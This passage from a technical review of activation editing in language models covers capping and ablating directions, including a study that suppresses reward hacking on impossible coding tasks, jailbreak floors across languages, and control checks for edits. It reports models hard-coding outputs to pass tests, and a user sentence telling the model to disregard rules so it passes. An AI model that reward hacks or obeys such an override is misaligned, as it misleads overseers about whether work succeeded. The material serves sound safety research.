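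To find a direction, they started from 103 earlier attempts, 42 of which had ended in a hack. They used 24 of these 42 to compute directions, 8 to choose the layer and thresholds, and the other 10 for testing. In the first group, they labelled the sentences of the model's reasoning that moved towards a hack and those that declined one. They subtracted the average of the other sentences from each set, which gave a hacking direction v_h and a declining direction v_d, both scaled to length one. The direction that they capped is

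u = (v_h − v_d) / |v_h − v_d|.

One might expect hacking and declining to point opposite ways, but the cosine between them was 0.35. Both directions must therefore contain something that hacking and declining share. If s is the unit vector along v_h + v_d, it is orthogonal to u, and

v_h = 0.57u + 0.82s,

v_d = −0.57u + 0.82s.

The part that v_h and v_d share makes up about two thirds of each vector's squared length. A cap on v_h alone would have restrained honest decisions too, because a state of 10v_d has a coordinate of 3.5 along v_h, but its coordinate along u is −5.7, well away from hacking.

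Meek and colleagues suspected that s represents being about to act, since both kinds of sentence tend to come just before the model acts. They computed a separate direction for the approach of the next action, using passages that contained neither hacking nor declining. This direction had a cosine of 0.63 with s and −0.24 with u. Lowering the coordinate along u therefore also pushes the model slightly towards finishing, which may explain some of the rise in honest submissions.

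In the tokens before a code change, the highest coordinate along u predicted a hack better than the average did. Hacking seems to begin with short spikes along u. This also favours a cap, which removes the spikes and leaves the rest of the reasoning alone.

The cap acted at layer 35 on every reasoning token the model generated. The table shows results on 30 impossible tasks and their original, solvable versions, with two attempts at each.

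| Condition | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap on u at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap on u at −4 | 5% | 78% | 77% |
| Cap on u at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap on u at −12 | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Cap on u at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Additive steering along u, −2 | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Additive steering along u, −6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Written specification in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |
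| Optimized vector, cap at −8 | 2% | 75% | 63% |
| Optimized vector, added at strength 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |

Lower thresholds reduced hacking more, and thresholds of −8 and below either cut it to 3 per cent or eliminated it. The share of original tasks solved hardly changed.

However, the test was too small to rank the better methods. With 60 attempts per condition, the difference between 3 per cent and 2 per cent is two hacks rather than one. The true rate for a method with no hacks could plausibly be as high as 4 per cent. The shares of solved tasks are uncertain by about nine points either way, so it isn't clear that the optimized additive vector improved the model's programming or that the optimized cap harmed it.

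Plain additive steering along u did about as well as the cap. The cap's advantage should be that it disturbs the model less, and Meek and colleagues propose a measure of this. If an edit moves a token's state by c along v, its size is

|c| √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unedited states. This expresses the move in standard deviations of the coordinate along v, given the rest of the state. Suppose that the square root is 0.5. Additive steering by −4 then moves every token by 2 standard deviations. A cap that lowers one token in ten by 4 moves the average token by only 0.2. In this experiment, the smaller disturbance brought no clear gain in ability, but the additive edits had done little damage either, which left almost nothing to improve.

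The written specification, a list of principles such as never hard-coding expected outputs, worked as well as most of the edits and needs no access to the model's internal states. Meek and colleagues argue that a prompt is easier to defeat. When they added a sentence to the user's message telling the model to disregard any rule that kept it from passing the tests, most of the specification's benefit disappeared. They didn't test the caps with the same sentence, so the experiment shows that the specification is fragile but not that a cap is more robust.

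The thresholds did not transfer to another kind of task. Meek and colleagues also tested 400 written questions that invite reward hacking without any programming. The coordinates had a different distribution there, so they set aside 91 of the questions to choose new settings. Additive steering along u, at a strength of −24 compared with −2 to −8 for code, reduced hacking from 42 to 28 per cent, so a direction found in one setting may be useful in another. A cap on a newly optimized vector reduced hacking to 18 per cent but raised the share of degenerate answers from 4 to 8 per cent. Adding a vector optimized in the same way reduced hacking to 6 per cent, with 11 per cent degenerate answers.

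### Thresholds in other languages

The same problem arises when users write in different languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the Assistant Axis of Qwen3-32B in 31 languages, using translations of 30 roles and 50 questions. The cosine between each new axis and the English one ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two separate English axes had a cosine of 0.969 and two separate Swahili axes had a cosine of 0.886, so noise explains only a small part of the difference between languages.

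They then compared the average default state in each language with the English floor at layers 46 to 53. Only the English average was above the floor, so the floor would raise the typical default reply in all 30 other languages. The averages tended to be further below the floor in languages with less text on the web.

In those languages, the floor would therefore act more like the reset to a constant described earlier than like a limit. Yoo and colleagues compared only average positions and did not run the model with a floor, so its effect on replies is unknown. The floor might damage replies or make the model safer in languages where its safety training is weaker.

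One remedy is to calibrate a separate floor for each language, but a floor at the local average would leave less room between normal and harmful behaviour in languages with little web text. In these languages, the default state was closer to the states in which jailbreaks succeeded. The distance averaged 5.7 per cent of the typical length of a state, compared with 8.0 per cent in languages with a lot of web text.

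Differences in the length of the states may also explain part of the gap. At layer 32, the average length ranged from 123 in Greek to 184 in Chinese. At a cosine of 0.2 to the axis, a Greek state of average length would have a coordinate of 25 and a Chinese one 37. Limiting the cosine would remove this source of error, but not the differences in direction.

Using each language's own axis seems to matter less than where the floor is set. In nine languages, Yoo and colleagues added multiples of either the English axis or the local one while the model faced a jailbreak. Steering towards the Assistant cut the share of clearly harmful replies from 51 to 23 per cent at the highest strength. The local axis did better than the English one by a statistically significant margin at only one strength, where the difference was 1.8 percentage points. No native speaker checked the machine translations,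 and another model judged the replies.

### No direct comparison with full ablation

No published experiment seems to have tested both a cap and full ablation along the same direction in the same model. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Meek and colleagues tested full ablation. Meek and colleagues compared their cap with additive steering, but that comparison doesn't show whether a cap preserves benign uses that ablation would destroy.

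The cap at 0 left reward hacking at 10 per cent, and full ablation along u at the same layer would probably leave at least as much. Both set positive coordinates to 0, but full ablation also raises negative ones to 0, which moves those tokens towards hacking. The caps that nearly eliminated hacking held the coordinate at −8 or lower, whereas full ablation always sets it to 0.

For the Assistant Axis, even a rough estimate isn't possible. Full ablation would set every persona's coordinate to zero, and its effect on harm would depend on whether zero lies above or below the floor. A fair test would apply ablation and capping to the same layers and tokens, choose a capping threshold at which both prevent about the same amount of harm, and then compare their effects on benign replies, including role-play and fiction.

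## Checking what an edit did

An edit can change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the concept behind v. The code may be editing the wrong layer, or any disturbance of that size might have had the same effect. The checks below are ordered roughly by how much work they take, starting with the least.

Ali Jalal-Kamali's *From Behavior to Mechanism*, published in August 2026, is a good example because it includes many of them. It studies the clarifying question mentioned earlier. Llama 3.3 70B received 100 requests with a slightly wrong tone or emphasis, such as an unkind premise for a message. It answered 58 and responded to the other 42 with a question, which Jalal-Kamali calls a derail. Other models labelled the replies by majority vote, without knowing which model had written them.

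### Confirming that the edit happened

The first step is to record v·h just before and just after the edit, at every layer and token that the edit should cover. After full ablation, the second value should be zero apart from rounding error. After a cap, no value should exceed τ, and values that were already below τ should be unchanged.

If the coordinate hasn't moved, the code is probably attached to the wrong layer or is changing a copy of the state. If it has grown, v may not have length one. If it is correct in the prompt but not in the reply, the edit stops when generation starts. After an edit at a single layer, checking the coordinate a few layers later is also useful, because the layers in between may have restored it.

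A run at zero strength shows whether the software changes the replies even without an edit. Jalal-Kamali collected the original replies from a commercial server but ran the edits on a separate copy of the model. Without an edit, the copy's replies received the same label as the server's on 48 of 50 items, so the change of system explains little of the results of the edits.

### Random directions and edits of equal size

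If removing a random direction changes the behaviour as much as removing v, the edit probably works by disturbing the model in general. The table compares the number of derails reported earlier, after Jalal-Kamali removed the derail direction, with the number after removing a random direction. Each half of the test data was tested with a derail direction fitted on the other half.

| Edit | First test half | Second test half |
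|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Derail direction removed | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Random direction removed | 19 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

The random edit changed the wording of 42 replies in the first half and 44 in the second. Although both directions had length one, the random edit was probably much smaller than the real one. The states have 8,192 entries and a median length of 12.1 at layer 40, so a typical coordinate along a random direction is about 12.1/√8192 ≈ 0.13. The size-matched control described earlier would be a stricter test.

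Additive steering makes this comparison easier because the size of the change doesn't depend on the state. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), adding random vectors of increasing strength had no systematic effect on how often a model declined to answer, unlike adding the abstention direction. The random-vector control used a single run.

Even pushes of equal length can disturb a model to different degrees. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore match edits by their effect on unrelated text, measured by the KL divergence between the edited and unedited predictions. For a small push of length c along v, this divergence is about

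½c² vᵀFv,

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. If vᵀFv is 4 for one direction and 1 for another, the second needs a push twice as long to cause the same disturbance.

With the disturbance matched in this way, Luo and colleagues compared an anti-sycophancy direction in Qwen3-14B with three kinds of control direction, with 320 of each. The real direction changed the gap between two answers' scores by 4.23 on average.

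| Control | Spread of cosines with the real direction | 95th percentile of effect | Larger effect than the real direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random within the eight main axes of variation | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

Random directions are a weak control because they are almost orthogonal to the real one. Shuffling the labels gives a stronger control. It randomly reverses which reply in each contrasting pair counts as showing the behaviour, then recomputes the average difference. But the resulting direction can be nearly the same as the original. If every pair differed by the same vector d, the shuffled average would be a multiple of d, so its cosine with the original would be 1 or −1 unless the differences cancelled completely. The four shuffled directions that outperformed the real one had cosines of 0.80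 to 0.93 with it. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing these cosines so that readers can tell whether a shuffled direction that outperforms the real one is unrelated to it or nearly the same.

A random direction is also a poor control if the edit learns its strength from the context. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports that random directions and single neurons were competitive with learned directions on six of 11 tasks when strengths were set this way. Much of an edit's effect can evidently come from the rule that sets its strength.

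### Varying the strength

If the direction carries the behaviour, a stronger edit should usually have a larger effect, at least until the text breaks down. One can test this by trying several values of s between 0 and 1 for ablation, and several thresholds for a cap. Jalal-Kamali varied the strength of additive steering at layer 40. The share of derails rose at every step, from 0 per cent at α = −12 to 40 per cent at α = 0 and 86 per cent at α = 12, and the replies stayed fluent.

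It is a bad sign when pushes in opposite directions have the same effect. Deepanshu Raj found this in *How Far Can You Steer?*, a November 2026 study of additive steering. On a scale from 0 to 4, free-form answers scored 1.86 for hallucination without an edit and about 2.08 with a push in either direction. The edit that should have reduced hallucination apparently just made the answers worse.

An average can also hide items that move the wrong way. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a steering vector has the opposite of its intended effect on 30 to 50 per cent of inputs. Counting the changes in each direction reveals such reversals. In Jalal-Kamali's first half, ablation stopped 14 derails and caused 2. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur only about four times in a thousand. In the second half, ablation stopped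 18 derails and caused none.

### Testing on the other half of the data

A direction fitted to 50 examples may reflect chance features of those examples, in which case it will work on them and fail on new ones. Fitting the direction on one half of the data and testing it on the other, then swapping the halves, as Jalal-Kamali did, tests every item once with a direction fitted without it. It also gives two estimates of the direction to compare.

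The two difference-in-means estimates had a cosine of 0.82. If each estimate is the true direction plus independent noise of the same size, each has a cosine of √0.82 ≈ 0.91 with the true direction. Ablating such an estimate leaves 1 − 0.82 = 18 per cent of the true feature's coordinate. Ridge regularization, a more elaborate fitting method, gave two directions that separated the test items about as well but had a cosine of 0.29, so difference in means was the more stable choice with so few examples.

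Splitting the data can't reveal a fault that both halves share. For example, derails were more common on ambiguous requests, so the direction might partly represent ambiguity. To test this, Jalal-Kamali trained a probe on the states of a much smaller model, which had not written any of the replies. A probe on the large model predicted its derails with 87 per cent accuracy. The probe on the small model predicted the same derails with 72 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. It could do so because the small model also represents what the requests are like, so some of the signal comes from the prompt.

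A direction and its test can also share a fault when both use the same answer letters. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built directions from questions where A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". They then reassigned the letters without changing the directions. Before the change, steering moved the scores by 4.63 towards the target, whether they measured the target by its letter or its meaning. When A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", steering still moved the scores by 3.00 towards the old letter, but moved them by 0.33 away from the intended meaning. On another set of questions, the effect mostly followed the meaning. Testing with new letters, or with none, shows whether the effect follows the letter or the meaning.

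Another check is to try the edit on new subject matter. Raj built sycophancy directions from questions on one topic, either politics or language-technology research, and applied them to the other. Among the nine cases with a clear effect on the original topic, the median direction kept 46.5 per cent of that effect on the new one.

### Benign tasks and a budget for lost ability

The most informative benign test uses the same feature as the unwanted behaviour. For the derail direction, this could be a request that the model should answer with a question because an essential detail is missing, such as a flight booking with no destination. If the edited model invents a destination, the edit has removed a useful skill along with the unwanted behaviour. Jalal-Kamali's ablation test covered only the awkward requests, so it can't rule out this loss.

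General ability needs a separate test. Raj, who proposed the limit on lost ability described earlier, studied four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction), survival instinct, preference for immediate reward and coordination with other AIs. Raj tried to increase and to decrease each behaviour in each model, for a total of 56 cases.

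For each case, Raj chose the layer by its effect on the behaviour, then used the limit to choose the strength, with budgets of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points of lost accuracy. The limit applied to three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (everyday situations). A strength counted as within budget only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed above the limit on all three tests. Raj then froze each setting and tested it on new questions. The middle columns of the table show how many settings passed each part of that test.

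| Budget | Cases with a usable setting | Behaviour still changed | Ability still within budget | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | – | – | 43 (76.8%) |

The effects on behaviour held up on new data, where the average gain was 0.124, compared with 0.125 on the data used for selection. Random, label-shuffled and KL-matched directions produced average gains close to zero. At the tightest budget, the limit on lost ability was usually the one that failed.

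Part of that failure is statistical. Suppose an edit changes the model's results on 5 per cent of the 1,172 new ARC questions, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. The true change in accuracy is zero, but its confidence interval still extends more than a point below zero, so the edit would fail a 1-point budget unless the test had more questions.

A budget also limits damage only on the tasks used to measure it. Raj tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on two other tasks. Accuracy on school maths problems fell by 10.2 points on average, and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 6.6 per cent on Wikipedia articles. The maths test had only 64 questions, so the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, but the average loss was more than three times the budget. The maths problems required the model to write out a solution,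 which gives an edit many more chances to cause an error than picking one of four answers does.

### Reading the replies

Multiple-choice tests can't detect a model that fails to end its replies. Raj also collected free-form replies in sets of three, one without an edit and one steered in each direction. In 12 of the 288 sets, at least one reply had not ended after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven when Raj steered against refusal and five towards hallucination.

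Raj removed these sets before another model scored the replies, so the published behaviour scores leave out some of the worst failures. It is better to report such failures separately. Repeated phrases and replies that reach the length limit are easy to count automatically, but a person should also read a sample. A reply can be grammatical and still fail to answer the question, or get a good score from an automatic judge by repeating one word.

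### Long conversations and the attention cache

A model caches a key and a value vector for each token in every attention layer so that it doesn't have to recompute the whole conversation for each new token. The keys help determine how much later tokens attend to each earlier token, and the values carry the information those tokens retrieve. If an edit acts at layer 20, every layer above it computes its keys and values from edited states, which stay in the cache. Switching the edit off halfway through a conversation therefore doesn't undo its effect on the cached keys and values. A fair comparison between an edited and an unedited continuation requires clearing the cache and processing the earlier text again.

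According to *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025), the effects of ordinary steering can build up because each new token is steered and also attends to earlier tokens that were steered.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested this over 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B. They steered towards concepts such as islands or textures and kept the edited cache throughout. Their own method removes from the direction the variation that the target concept shares with other concepts. The figures below are averages over the first three and last three turns.

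| Method | Fluent replies | Replies that express the concept |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |
| Difference in means, added | 65% → 13% | 51% → 50% |
| Cleaned direction, added | 98% → 83% | 95% → 98% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |

Steering with the plain difference in means made the model get stuck repeating text. Steering with the cleaned direction, using the same code, degraded the output much less, so a persistent cache doesn't ruin every edit.

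These figures don't prove that the cache caused the loops, because the model also rereads its own repetitive replies. Rebuilding the cache from the plain text, without the edit, before each new turn is one way to test this. If the loops continue, the text alone is enough to sustain them.

Full ablation and caps should be less prone to this build-up, because repeating them doesn't move the coordinate any further. But the rest of the state can still drift, and an edit can also change which earlier tokens the model attends to. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik argue in *Don't Lose Focus* that steering often harms reasoning and retrieval by drawing attention away from important parts of the context. A long-conversation test should therefore check fluency and include questions about details from the first few turns.

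### What a successful ablation proves

Across both halves of Jalal-Kamali's data, removing the direction v stopped 32 of 44 derails. This is evidence that those 32 derails depended on something along v, but only for this model, these requests and a replacement value of zero.

Ablation doesn't show that the direction is sufficient, but the steering experiment provides evidence that it is, since adding the direction raised the share of derails to 86 per cent. Ablation also doesn't show what the direction represents, because removing a direction can stop a behaviour that the direction doesn't represent. A direction for ambiguity, or for being about to ask something, could pass the same test. Other directions might also have worked, as with the truth cones described earlier.

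The 12 remaining derails may have survived because the model has a second route to the behaviour that doesn't use v. The estimated direction may also have missed part of the feature, and the 18 per cent calculated above might be enough to trigger some derails. A third possibility is that the component along v needs to go below zero. Additive steering at −12 eliminated derails, which is consistent with this, but adding a vector as long as a typical state could suppress a behaviour in many ways. With a larger sample, one could compute a new difference in means between the surviving derails and the other replies in the edited model. If removing that direction as well prevents the remaining derails on new data, v was only part of the mechanism.

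An ablation that changes nothing proves even less. The model may keep a copy of the information elsewhere, or self-repair may hide the loss.

### The interpretability illusion

An edit can also change the output through a route that the unedited model never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They studied patching, which replaces a coordinate with its value from another prompt, but they note that the same intuition applies to the ablation formula.

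The paper's toy network turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as twice the second value plus the third, so the output is always x. The first value tracks the input but isn't used to compute the output, so it is disconnected. The second is dormant because it would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero. Only the third passes x to the output.

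The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected direction with the dormant one. The table shows the effect of fully ablating v when x = 1.

| Direction removed | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First (disconnected) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second (dormant) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third (carries the signal) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| v, the mixture | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0 |

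Removing v has the same effect on the output as removing the true direction, although v is orthogonal to the true direction. The coordinate along v is nonzero because of the disconnected value. Subtracting the component along v pushes the dormant value to −0.5, which cancels the signal. Anyone who looked only at the output would conclude that the network stores x along v.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on the task of identifying who receives something in a sentence. They trained a direction in the hidden activations of one MLP layer so that patching it would make the model prefer the wrong name. To test for the illusion, they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, then patched again. They ran a similar test on a direction in the residual stream, using the attention heads known to read it. A value of 100 per cent in the middle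 column means that the average preference for the right name is gone.

| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a component that doesn't affect the layer's output, and patching the whole layer slightly improved the model's performance. The residual-stream direction passed both tests. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding one is weak evidence of what the layer has learned.

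In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and argue that the effects it describes are ordinary facts about the geometry of a network's activations, which a good method should discover. They also point out that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2 per cent of answers, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a task usually depends on several components, so removing nearly half of the preference through one of them is a lot. It is harder to answer Wu and colleagues' objection that, in a second experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts.

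Wu and colleagues also argue that the test rejects correct directions. In the toy network, patching the third value from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5. After they remove the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output, the same patch gives only 1.8. But their calculation leaves the shortened direction at a length of 0.45. If it is rescaled to length one, the patch gives 5 again, and so does a patch along the mixture v after the same removal and rescaling. In this network, the test doesn't distinguish the true direction from the mixture at either length. Makelov and colleagues note that a rotation of the hidden values would make v the true direction and the third value part of the mixture. Calling one of them illusory requires other knowledge about which components perform the task, such as that from earlier studies of this task in GPT-2.

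The edits in the earlier sections are less exposed to this problem, for two reasons. They act on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues found no direction that all later components ignore. Most of them also use a difference in means, which can contain a dormant direction only through noise, because a dormant coordinate has the same value in both groups. The second reason doesn't apply to directions that researchers train for their effect on the output, such as the truth cones and the optimized vector against reward hacking.
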